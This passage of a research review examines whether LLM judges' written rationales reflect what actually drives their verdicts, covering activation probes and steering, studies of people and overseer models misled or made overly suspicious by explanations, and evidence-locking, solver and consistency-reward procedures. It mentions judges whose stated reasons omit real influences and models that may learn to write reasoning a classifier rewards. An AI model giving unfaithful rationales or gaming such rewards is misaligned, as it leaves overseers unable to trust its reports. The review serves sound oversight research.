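| Whether an action is acceptable | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probe did worst on logical deduction, where traces improved accuracy most, as expected from the argument from difficulty. On anachronisms, its AUC for predicting the model's own answers was 0.999. Gemma 2 9B answered those questions correctly 88 per cent of the time, so a probe that tracked only the correct answers would have had an AUC of about 0.88. The probe could therefore also predict nearly all of the model's mistakes from the activations before the trace.

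To test whether w affected the answer, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations at every token the model wrote:

new activations = activations + αw

A positive α pushed the model towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". This often reversed correct answers, more often than an equally strong push in a random direction. The random pushes also reversed some answers, at rates up to the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing.

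The traces changed along with the answers. On one sports question, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and gave the wrong answer that followed. On another question, a model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit but concluded that the sentence "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible. Another model classified a random sample of 200 traces with reversed answers. It judged that 47 had false premises that supported the answer, 40 had true premises that did not support it, and 108 had false premises that did not support it. It classified the other five as sound, which must be a mistake because all the answers were wrong. More than half of the traces were therefore incoherent, meaning that their premises did not support the answer, and incoherence became more common as the steering grew stronger.

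The researchers applied the push throughout the output, including the tokens of the final answer, so it may have changed the answer directly instead of altering an early decision that then shaped the trace. The results also carried over poorly to GPT-OSS-20B, a reasoning model. The probe's AUC was above 0.9 on anachronisms but considerably lower than the other models' on the remaining questions, and steering hardly changed any answers. Cox and colleagues suggest that reasoning models make more of the decision in the trace. Their evidence for early commitment therefore applies mainly to judges that write a short explanation, and much less to judges that use extended thinking.

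### What else a probe might detect

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) argue in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that finding an answer in a model's activations does not show that the model has decided on it. Just before a model writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name. A probe that finds "B" there may have detected the next word rather than the final answer.

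To separate these possibilities, Han and colleagues looked at points where a model was about to mention a candidate that it would later reject. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned and another to predict the final answer from the same activations. The difference between the two, after allowing for guessing, is

gap = (accuracy for next mention − chance) − (accuracy for final answer − chance)

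On artificial puzzles with several candidates, a probe of Qwen3.5-4B's activations predicted which candidate the model would mention next 96.6 per cent of the time, against 23.4 for guessing. It predicted the final answer 22.1 per cent of the time, against 18.6 for guessing. The probe's advantage over guessing was therefore about 70 percentage points larger for the next mention than for the final answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, the difference was 58 points. To check that the probe could find the final answer, the researchers added an artificial signal for it to the activations. The probe detected the signal even at a tenth of full strength, though a model might represent its answer in some other form.

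The same paper reports the opposite result for Qwen3-8B answering general-knowledge questions with thinking on. The probe predicted the final answer better than the next option the trace would mention, beating its baseline by 63 points for the final answer and 23 for the next mention. It could predict the final answer before the trace had mentioned any option. When the model was going to be wrong, the probe predicted its wrong answer 80 per cent of the time and the correct answer 12 per cent. The model, questions, probe and positions all differed from those in the puzzle experiment, so the comparison does not show which difference reversed the result.

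Han and colleagues' own attempts at intervention were largely inconclusive. A steering test failed its initial check because it changed none of 400 answers. In another test, they replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The next name the model wrote changed to match in 70 per cent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent. This kind of intervention can evidently make a model mention a different candidate without choosing it, although Han and colleagues treat the test as exploratory.

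Their objection is strongest against probes placed in the middle of a trace. A judge's trace mentions answers A and B repeatedly, so a probe that finds "A" halfway through may only be detecting that the model is about to mention A. The objection is weaker against Cox and colleagues, who probed the model before the trace began, when it was about to start reasoning rather than name its answer. Even there, the activations might represent a fact about the question, such as an impossible combination of dates, that the model has not yet used to reach an answer. Cox and colleagues think their probes detect general concepts like "impossible" rather than a stored answer. Similarly, a judge's early activations could represent that one answer is longer without the judge having chosen it.

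### What judges' activations contain

*Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) applied probes and steering to judge models. Its most striking results come from the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the answer that looks better is worse. Fifty open-weight judges compared each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged the results to cancel any preference for position. The table shows the judges' agreement with human labels, where guessing would give 0.5.

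| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| The judges' verdicts | 0.456 |
| Always choosing the shorter answer | 0.799 |
| Probe on the judges' activations | 0.846 |
| The same, with surface features removed | 0.686 |
| The same, with surface features removed and labels shuffled | 0.507 |

The nine surface features included length, position and formatting. Removing them matters because the benchmark's design made length a good predictor of the right answer, so the probe could have done well just by learning to prefer short answers. The remaining 0.686 suggests that the activations also held information about quality that the verdicts did not reflect.

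The probe had an advantage over the verdicts because it learned from human labels for the same benchmark. When Mukherjee and Sitaram used 256 such labels to train probes and to fine-tune the judges themselves, the probes scored 0.774 on LLMBar and the fine-tuned judges scored 0.881, using four judges. The probe's lead over the verdicts was also smaller across eight benchmarks, where a simpler probe averaged 0.694 and the order-averaged verdicts 0.625. On two of those benchmarks, the verdicts did slightly better. When judges scored single answers against a rubric, probes had no advantage.

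Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish the claim that people's preferences can be decoded from a judge's activations, which the probes establish, from the claim that the activations influence the verdict. They tested the second claim in 41 judges by copying in activations from a run with the answers swapped. The copied activations first changed the verdict at a median of 58 per cent of the way through the layers, well before the verdict became readable at about 91 per cent. Disabling a few components also reduced the judges' position bias by 33 to 54 per cent, while disabling random ones reduced it by about 3 per cent.

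The paper does not establish the remaining claim, that the judge used the decoded information to reach its verdict. A judge's activations might encode that answer A follows the instructions better, while B's length determines the verdict. Consistent with this, removing the direction that represented length eliminated the judges' bias towards longer answers but did not improve their agreement with people. Even without that bias, having the information available was evidently not enough to make the judges use it.

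The experiment is also weak evidence about written reasons. Mukherjee and Sitaram took each verdict from the probabilities the judge assigned to the possible verdicts, and they do not describe the judges writing traces first, although the fifty included reasoning models such as QwQ-32B. An appendix gives a figure of about 80 per cent for judges committing to a verdict before their chain of thought, but no details of the test. The gap between 0.456 and 0.846 is therefore between activations and immediate verdicts. Writing a trace might narrow it, since Jayarao and colleagues' largest judge did much better on hard chat questions with thinking turned on.

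### Translating internal activity into text

A probe can predict only what it was trained to predict, such as which answer a judge will prefer. A broader approach is to translate a model's activations into ordinary language. Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), reports that this is proving practical, whereas a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been hard to achieve. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A translation of a judge's activations could reveal an influence on the verdict that the trace leaves out. The translation could itself be unfaithful, so researchers would have to test it as they test traces, for example by changing the activity it describes and checking whether the verdict changes.

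## Studies of people and models who read a judge's reasons

A reader deciding whether to accept a verdict needs a way to tell good reasons from merely plausible ones, because mistaken verdicts usually come with reasons that support them. The reader may be a person or another model, often called an overseer, that checks the judge's work. Most of the studies below gave readers an ordinary answer with an explanation rather than a judge's verdict with its reasons. The reader's task is similar because a verdict is one kind of answer, but applying the results to judges takes some extrapolation.

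### Sensitivity and criterion

A reader who starts rejecting more wrong verdicts may have become better at spotting them, or may just be rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which comes from research on perception, separates the two. Rejecting a wrong verdict counts as a hit, and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm. If H and F are the rates of hits and false alarms,

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

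criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong verdicts from right ones. The criterion is how much doubt the reader needs before rejecting, and a lower value means greater readiness to reject. In this invented example, four readers each see 100 wrong and 100 right verdicts.

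| Reader | Hits | False alarms | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees no rationale | 84 | 16 | 168 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Persuaded by the rationale | 69 | 7 | 162 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Made suspicious by the rationale | 93 | 31 | 162 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Helped by the rationale | 93 | 7 | 186 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

The persuaded and suspicious readers make the same number of correct decisions, so accuracy alone would not distinguish them. Only the last reader is better than the first at telling correct verdicts from incorrect ones.

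### Overseers that rejected correct work

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026; not the paper on acknowledged biases with the same main title) applied this method to models acting as overseers. Five models checked restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. Le Sel met all three conditions. Chateau West was too expensive, and one review complained about an 80-dollar meal for two. The models were always given the evidence against a wrong recommendation.

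The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and varied the procedural trace, a list of the steps the recommending model had supposedly taken. These traces came from a template and did not record real reasoning. The longest version added a claim to have double-checked one condition, which was false whenever the recommendation was wrong. The table shows the pooled results when the reviews did not state which restaurant they described.

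| Procedural trace | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Short | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Detailed | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Detailed, with extra claim | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

Longer traces made the overseers more suspicious, so they rejected more correct work, but the traces did not hide errors. The evidence that sensitivity (d′) stayed the same is weaker than the evidence that false alarms rose. The overseers missed about four of 285 wrong recommendations without a trace and none with a detailed trace, and when hit rates are this close to 100 per cent, d′ depends heavily on a few cases.

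The effect also varied greatly between models. Qwen3-Next-80B's false-alarm rate rose from 58 per cent with no trace to 96 per cent with the longest one. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose by only 8 and 11 points, which could be chance. Qwen's average stated confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94.4 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (94.9).

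Labelling each review with the name of its restaurant prevented many of the false alarms. With the longest trace, the false alarm rate fell from 96 to 65 per cent for Qwen, from 75 to 54 for MiniMax M2.5 and from 58 to 30 for Gemma 3 27B. Without labels, about 60 per cent of the reasons for wrongly rejecting a recommendation were that the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review described. That objection was fair, and it disappeared once the reviews were labelled.

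Longer traces still increased the false alarm rate when the reviews had labels, from 25 to 65 per cent for Qwen. In about half of the remaining reasons, the overseers counted it as a fault that no review confirmed one of the conditions.

### Explanations that won acceptance for wrong answers

Two other studies found the opposite effect. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 judges assessed answers to questions about images, including medical scans and charts. The judges saw the same answers with no explanation, with a plain justification, with step-by-step reasoning, or with an argument using one of 41 persuasion techniques. The table shows the average percentage of answers they rejected.

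| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6 | 11.7 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9 | 12.6 |

Explanations made the judges more willing to accept both wrong and right answers. On the scale used above, c rose by about 0.4, with no clear change in average sensitivity. Accuracy fell by less than two points because the judges also accepted more right answers, which largely offset the extra errors. On average, persuasion techniques had no effect beyond that of a plain justification. Judges accepted 36 to 39 per cent of the wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" once those answers came with a plausible explanation.

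Some judges did better with explanations. GPT-5.6 Luna rejected 38.5 per cent of wrong answers when it read a plain justification and 28.1 per cent without one, and it rejected fewer right answers. But explanations misled it on a separate set of images.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested judges on answers to factual questions. The judges saw either a model's short answer alone or the answer with the reasoning trace that led to it. In one trace, about when Toyota first came to the United States, Qwen3-8B mentioned 1957, the correct year, but settled on 1958. The judges had no documents to consult and gave their verdicts without writing any reasoning of their own.

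The next table converts the results for 500 of Qwen3-8B's answers, 23.2 per cent of which were right, into rejection rates and d′. The conversion treats the paper's error rates as shares of all answers because the figures add up only that way, although the paper describes them as shares of wrong or right answers.

| Judge | Wrong answers rejected: answer only | With trace | Right answers rejected: answer only | With trace | d′: answer only | With trace |
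|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 16% | 4% | 1.02 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 77% | 9% | 25% | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 9% | 44% | 1.88 | 1.59 |

Reading the traces made the weak judge more likely to accept an answer and the two strong judges less likely to. Tu and colleagues say strong judges use the traces to find errors, and Claude's accuracy rose from 75.8 to 84.0 per cent. But more than three-quarters of the answers were wrong, so a judge could gain accuracy just by rejecting more. Claude's estimated sensitivity fell, and it rejected 44 per cent of the right answers.

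With the traces, Qwen3-8B accepted 99 per cent of all answers to school mathematics problems. Because 94 per cent of those answers were right, its accuracy as a judge rose instead, from 75.2 to 94.6 per cent.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and traces, every judge, including the strong ones, accepted more answers after seeing the traces. Smooth writing seems to be part of the reason. Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant sentences at the start of Qwen3-8B's traces, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. GPT-4o then accepted 18.4 per cent of the answers, down from 48.6 per cent, although the answers had not changed.

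### Why the results point in opposite directions

Differences between models cannot fully explain the conflict, because two of the studies tested Gemma 3 27B and found opposite effects. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the longest procedural trace raised the rate at which Gemma rejected correct recommendations from 37 to 58 per cent, but in the image study, step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate at which it rejected correct answers from 33.3 to 9.5 per cent.

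The tasks differed in how easily the reader could check the answer. The restaurant overseers had the decisive evidence as text and caught 99 per cent of errors when given no trace. The image judges had to interpret a picture, and without an explanation they missed more than half of the wrong answers. The judges of factual questions had only their memory to rely on. A reader who cannot check the answer independently has more reason to treat the explanation as evidence.

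Persuasive explanations can still mislead judges who can check the answer. Cai and colleagues also used 70 easier image questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93.2 per cent of the time. On these questions, persuasive explanations lowered the share of wrong answers the judges rejected from 84 to 77 per cent.

The texts also differed in content. The procedural traces said that checks had been done but gave hardly any facts to show that a condition had been met. The image explanations gave specific reasons for the answer. When Cai and colleagues replaced these explanations with generic text, the judges became slightly more likely to reject answers. Reasoning copied from a different question raised the rejection of correct answers by 30.7 points. The generic text most resembles a procedural trace, and its effect was in the same direction.

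Instructions may also affect the verdict. The restaurant overseers' prompt included a warning that the assistant was sometimes wrong and an instruction to verify its claims. Each recommendation also had to meet every condition, so a detailed trace gave the overseers more claims to doubt. Cai and colleagues found that telling judges to decide conservatively increased their rejection of wrong answers by a quarter on average, although it did not help every judge.

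The wording of the question can have an even larger effect. When Arunkumar V asked judges whether acting on an explanation would work, instead of whether its reasons were correct, GPT-6 Luna's AUC for identifying useful explanations rose from 0.62 to 0.97. The AUC of Qwen3.8-27B, a weaker model, rose only from 0.56 to 0.67.

These differences suggest that readers accept specific, fluent reasons when they cannot easily check them, but distrust lists of checks the judge claims to have made when they have evidence and are instructed to verify. This remains a hypothesis, because none of the experiments varied the evidence, the content and the instructions together.

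### Trials with people

Concern about persuasive explanations is older than reasoning models. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Si and colleagues (2023) found that showing people retrieved passages avoided this over-reliance in fact-checking. In both studies, explanations that gave both sides reduced over-reliance but made people trust correct advice less.

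*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the recent trial that comes closest to testing a judge's rationale. The judge checked sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models. For each sentence, it searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and ruled on whether the sentence was accurate. People then rated the same sentences while seeing different parts of the judge's output. The main results cover 280 sentences on which the judge had low confidence and was right only 60.5 per cent of the time.

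When the judge was right, people working alone were 71.3 per cent accurate. Their accuracy rose to 79.3 per cent when they saw the judge's search results and quoted evidence, and to 86 per cent when they also saw its reasoning and verdicts. When the judge was wrong, the evidence alone did not lower accuracy, but adding the reasoning and verdicts made people significantly less accurate than they were without help. Overall, accuracy improved only when people saw the evidence without the reasoning or verdicts. Reasoning shown without a verdict did not cause clear over-reliance, so much of the risk seems to come from showing reasoning and a verdict together.

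In a later round, once people had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate than they were without it. The rationales were short and highly structured. None of the trials described here gave people a judge's long reasoning trace comparing two answers.

Easy access to evidence may limit the harm from explanations. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to decide whether to rely on a model's verdicts about public claims, with the source documents one click away. People relied on wrong verdicts in 39.5 per cent of cases when they saw an explanation of the verdict and 35.5 per cent when they saw none, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did replace some of the checking, as 57 per cent of those who saw them opened all the documents, compared with 83 per cent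 of those who saw none.

### Three meanings of "interpretable"

A rationale might be called interpretable because readers find it clear, trust it, or make better decisions with it. Studies that measure one of these can be misleading about the others.

In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had 100 people rate the clarity of explanations on a five-point scale. Raw traces from DeepSeek-R1 scored about 3.4, while summaries of the same traces scored about 4.5 and took less mental effort to read. The participants did not have to decide whether any answer was right.

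Palod and colleagues asked each participant to accept or reject DeepSeek-R1's answers to eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Four answers were right and four were wrong. Most participants could not solve the problems themselves. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation, and the table shows the percentage of answers each group rejected.

| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
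|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45.8 | 39.6 |
| Raw trace | 46.0 | 25.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 49.0 | 34.0 |
| Argument for the answer | 42.0 | 26.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 53.1 | 32.3 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures suggest instead that the raw trace helped people make this distinction about as well as the two-sided arguments did. People who saw the trace accepted more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly as many wrong ones. Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the figures, was 0.16 with the answer alone, 0.57 with the trace and 0.54 with both sides. Accuracy was 60.4 per cent in both the trace and two-sided groups. People who saw arguments for both sides did catch more wrong answers, which matters if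 accepting an error is especially harmful. But each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so differences of a few points could easily be chance.

The same participants rated whether the explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They found the raw trace helpful in 56.5 per cent of cases and the argument for the answer helpful in 83.0 per cent. But a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written that argument afterwards, so it did not record how R1 had reached its answer. People's sense of understanding was therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation was faithful.

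Trust can also have little to do with the quality of the reasons. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 people a model's moral verdict on a scene, with reasoning that was either sound or contained one planted flaw. Trust in the model correlated with agreement with its verdict at 0.82. People noticed 69 per cent of contradictions and 66 per cent of invented details, but only 39 per cent of omissions, and they reported an error in 15.5 per cent of the sound explanations. A confident tone made them less likely to notice flaws but did not change their trust. The result for omissions is a particular concern for judge models, because a rationale that leaves out the influence of an author label may contain no false statement for a reader to notice.

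People's preferences are not a reliable guide to what helps them find errors either. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had 50 people look for planted errors in six formats of reasoning. With the most popular format, which set out a plan and then carried it out, people located 57.1 per cent of the planted errors and reported errors in 19.2 per cent of the correct texts. With plain step-by-step reasoning, they located 95.5 per cent of the planted errors and reported errors in 7.7 per cent of the correct texts. Each figure rests on a small number of judgments, but the plain format did better on both measures, so the difference is not just that it made people readier to report errors.

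More structure therefore does not necessarily help people check an answer. The effect of reflection on human readers remains largely untested in these trials, because none of the six formats had the model reconsider its answer. DeepSeek-R1's raw traces do contain passages where the model reconsiders, but Palod and colleagues did not test them separately from the rest of the trace.

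## Trials of procedures that tie the verdict to recorded evidence

Readers often cannot tell whether a rationale gives the reasons behind a verdict. Some researchers have therefore tried a procedure called evidence locking. The judge first records evidence from the case without choosing a winner. It may not edit the record afterwards, and it must base its verdict on the record alone.

If the judge really uses nothing but the record, the probability of a verdict is

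p(verdict | case, cue) = Σ p(record | case, cue) × p(verdict | record)

where the sum runs over all possible records. A cue, such as an author label, can then no longer affect the verdict directly, but it can still affect what the judge records. The procedure also has to make the judge obey its record. Xu's fact-checking judges often ruled against evidence that they had listed themselves.

### Locked evidence and misleading labels

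Tapwal and colleagues tested evidence locking by having five open models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compare pairs of summaries under five conditions. In most experiments, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other. Two people checked 100 pairs; one called 94 of them ties and the other called 92 ties.

| Condition | Labels on the summaries |
|---|---|
| Blind | None |
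| True | Summary 1 from a language model, summary 2 from older software |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges that carry no information |
| Reveal-after | Swapped labels for the first verdict, then the "true" labels for a second |

Because one model wrote both summaries, "true" is only the name of the default arrangement here.

The ordinary judge gave a verdict and a brief explanation. The criterion-guided judge first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The locked judge worked in three turns. In the first, it wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that supported them, and gave no verdict. In the second, it scored each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion, using only those notes. In the third, it combined the scores, ranked the summaries and justified the ranking in one sentence that referred to the notes.

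Tapwal and colleagues also padded one summary with redundant text, or rewrote it in a more confident tone. The table gives the range of shifts across the five judges, in percentage points.

| Procedure | Verdicts that changed after the reveal | Shift to the wordier summary | Shift to the more confident summary | Ties without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76–85% | 4–11 | 4–11 | 0% |
| Criterion-guided | 76–82% | 9–14 | 8–14 | 71–84% |
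| Locked evidence | 5–22% | 0–2 | 0–2 | 82–94% |

Criterion-guided judges were the most easily swayed by wordiness and confidence, and their explanations echoed these cues most often. Tapwal and colleagues think an assertive tone earns too much credit on criteria such as fluency. Asking a judge to reason through a list of criteria can therefore make it easier to manipulate.

### Whether the judges were following the labels

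The paper measures label-following as the share of movement away from the blind verdicts that goes towards the summary the label favours. The ordinary judges scored 1.00 with the true labels and about 0 with the flipped ones. A judge that followed labels would have scored high both times. The scores are based on how often each ordinary judge chose summary 1 in 1,000 comparisons.

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Flipped labels |
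|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both the true and the flipped labels moved all five judges towards summary 1. Swapping the labels made a net difference of 20 percentage points for Gemma, 10 for Llama and none for the other three. Most of the movement therefore came from something other than a preference for the label "language model", perhaps a tendency to pick summary 1 when labels are present. But this would not explain every result, because the placebo badges moved Qwen towards summary 2.

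The revisions are just as hard to explain by saying that the judges followed the labels. Mistral and Zephyr chose summary 1 every time under the flipped labels. After the reveal, Mistral changed 76 per cent of its verdicts and Zephyr changed 82 per cent. If the revision test used the same pairs, they must have switched away from summary 1 just when it received the label that supposedly attracted them. They may have switched because being asked again suggested that their first verdict was wrong. Asking the judges to rule again with the same labels would have tested this, but the paper reports no such control.

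The locked judges' stability is also hard to interpret because they declared so many ties. A judge that called every pair a tie would never change its verdict or follow a cue. Ties were usually correct for these pairs, but the experiment cannot show whether locking protects a verdict when one answer is better. The paper also gives no confidence intervals or results from repeated runs.

### Locked evidence when people prefer one answer

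*Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026) used much stronger judges and pairs in which people had preferred one answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both with extended thinking, judged 1,500 pairs in both orders under four procedures, for 24,000 judgments in all. In the standard procedure, the judge explained its reasoning, named the decisive criterion and chose an answer. In the structured procedure, it also had to list its criteria and quote evidence from both answers, still in one call. In the locked-evidence procedure, one call wrote the record and a second call gave the verdict without seeing the question or the answers. In the last procedure, separate calls assessed each answer before another call compared the two assessments.

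| Procedure | Claude's agreement with people | GPT-5's agreement with people | Tokens per judgment (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75.3% | 75.8% | 1,279 |
| Structured | 76.0% | 75.6% | 1,864 |
| Locked evidence | 71.7% | 70.0% | 4,183 |
| Locked, answers assessed separately | 67.3% | 69.2% | 6,825 |

Asking for evidence did no harm, but locking, which makes the verdict rely on that evidence, lowered agreement on all three datasets. Compared with the structured procedure, it lowered agreement by 4.3 points for Claude (95 per cent confidence interval 2.8 to 5.7) and 5.6 points for GPT-5 (4.2 to 7.0). It also raised the share of verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places, by 9.5 points for Claude and 8.0 points for GPT-5.

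Singh attributes the loss to distinctions that the record leaves out and the final call cannot recover. Another model's reading of Claude's explanations fits this. They mentioned the criterion that had decided the matter for people in 72.1 per cent of structured judgments and 65.2 per cent of locked ones. Some of the loss may also come from extra ties, which the judges could declare and which presumably counted as disagreement. Variation in the models' outputs from run to run could also have contributed, because a procedure with more calls has more chances to vary.

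These results do not contradict those of Tapwal and colleagues, because Singh did not test misleading cues. A locked judge could resist labels and still be worse at identifying the better answer. The procedures also differ. Tapwal and colleagues told the judge to use only its notes, but their published prompt still includes the summaries. Singh recommends keeping the record for auditors and letting the final judge see the original answers too. That would restore the missing detail, but things not in the record could then influence the verdict.

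Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, tried a looser constraint. Four models answered each question, and a 7-billion-parameter judge could override the most common answer only if its own choice appeared word for word in the retrieved documents and the common answer did not. If neither appeared there but a separately derived answer did, that answer could replace them. On 300 questions, 17.3 per cent of answers were exactly right under this rule, compared with 15.7 per cent for the unconstrained judge and 15.3 per cent for the most common answer, a gain of five questions over the judge. The rule limits the damage a bad judge can do, but an answer can appear in a document that does not support it.

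### Letting a solver derive the decision

A program can tie a decision to the record more strictly than an instruction can. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales*, a September 2026 paper, describes VERDICT, a system that decides whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. A language model translates the trial's requirements into logical conditions and fills in the patient's values. It marks each value as observed in the record, supplied by a stated policy on missing information, or unknown. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, then makes the decision. The solver also finds the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision, and a language model puts the result into words.

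Suppose a trial requires stage IV cancer and adequate kidney function. The patient has stage III cancer, the record contains no kidney test, and the policy is to assume normal results. The solver finds the patient ineligible and identifies the cancer stage as the condition that would have to change. The rationale also includes the assumption about kidney function. If the patient failed both requirements, the solver would have to list both. This avoids the problem Arunkumar V found in explanations of housing denials, which often gave one obstacle and omitted another.

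The developers compared VERDICT with systems in which a language model makes the decision. They edited the records of rejected patients to remove the obstacles that each system had cited, then ran the system again. The comparison systems reversed between 26.6 and 65.0 per cent of their rejections. A clinician who audited some of the edited records found about 80 per cent of the edits valid, so even a perfect system might not have reversed every rejection. As with the housing denials, an unchanged decision may mean only that the stated reasons were incomplete.

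In VERDICT, a solver calculates both the decision and its stated conditions from the same formal record, so changing those conditions must reverse the decision. That guarantee is mathematical, but it covers only the record. If the language model misreads the patient's notes, the solver will correctly follow the record to the wrong decision.

Another test covered only the step from evidence to decision. The developers gave ordinary systems a verified list of conditions, with the policy on missing information already applied to each. Even then, only 71 to 81 per cent of their decisions matched what the policy required. A language model given the right record may still not follow it when deciding, which is a reason to have a program do that step.

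Using a solver did not reduce VERDICT's accuracy. With GPT-5-mini on 363 patient-trial pairs, its F1 score was 0.828, compared with 0.776 for the best ordinary system. Of its 59 disagreements with the reference labels, 31 came from handling missing information differently and 10 from misreading the text. A clinician preferred its rationales to those of one rival in 13 of 16 cases, with three ties, and to those of another in 11 of 16, with two ties. These preferences are evidence that the rationales are useful, but the samples are small and the comparisons did not test faithfulness.

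This method suits trial eligibility because the rules are explicit. To use it to compare two travel articles, someone would first have to turn "engaging" into conditions a solver could check, and they would make much of the judgment in doing so.

### Rewarding reasoning that implies the decision

Training can also push a model to make its decision follow from its reasoning. Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, trained models to answer questions from documents, or to refuse when the documents did not contain the answer. One model reasoned that Josef Bican had scored the most goals in world football, with 805, then replied that it could not find an answer. The researchers added a reward for consistency:

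reward = classifier's score for how strongly the reasoning implies the decision to answer or refuse

The measure of agreement between reasoning and decision rose by an average of 8 per cent. A combined score for correct answers, proper refusals and good citations fell by an average of 1.2 per cent, with declines in five of six settings. The agreement measure relies on the same kind of classifier as the reward, so the models may partly have learned to write reasoning that the classifier accepts.

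An entailment reward does not need human-written reasons, unlike the rewards for matching human critiques described earlier. But it measures only whether the reasoning supports the decision. A model can earn it whether the reasoning guided the decision or was written to fit a decision made early, and even if the decision is wrong.

*IVT-Guard* (2026) addresses the last problem in a model that judges whether content is real or AI-generated. A second model reads the judge's reasoning with the answer removed and decides which verdict it supports. The consistency reward is positive only if that verdict, the judge's verdict and the correct verdict all match. The penalty is larger when sound reasoning precedes a wrong verdict than when a correct verdict contradicts the reasoning.

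Removing the answer matters because a checker that knows the answer may read it into the reasoning. In *Prioritizing the Best* (2026), the checker sees both the reasoning and the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026), a checker predicts the answer from the question and the reasoning without seeing it, but a capable checker could solve an easy question without using the reasoning.

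### Stating a duty to correct errors

A simpler approach is to tell the model to base its verdict on the evidence. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, had eight models write rulings on 120 US Supreme Court cases. The researchers planted a false procedural fact in one side's argument, usually about the lower court's decision, and left the case record correct. They used one prompt that gave only the role and the task, and another that also told the judge to evaluate arguments by their legal merit and the evidence in the record.

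Stating the duty in the prompt raised the share of rulings that openly corrected the error from 0.09 to 0.25. The share rose from 0.53 to 0.84 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.01 to 0.28 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but barely changed for two other models. The rulings therefore gave more information about how the judge had treated the false claim. The duty did not noticeably change how often rulings adopted the error, which was rare with either prompt (2.9 per cent overall).

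The low adoption rate does not show that the models checked the record, since they may have remembered these famous cases. The labels are also uncertain, because in a sample of rulings, a majority of three human annotators confirmed only 5 of the 15 adoptions that the automatic labelling found.

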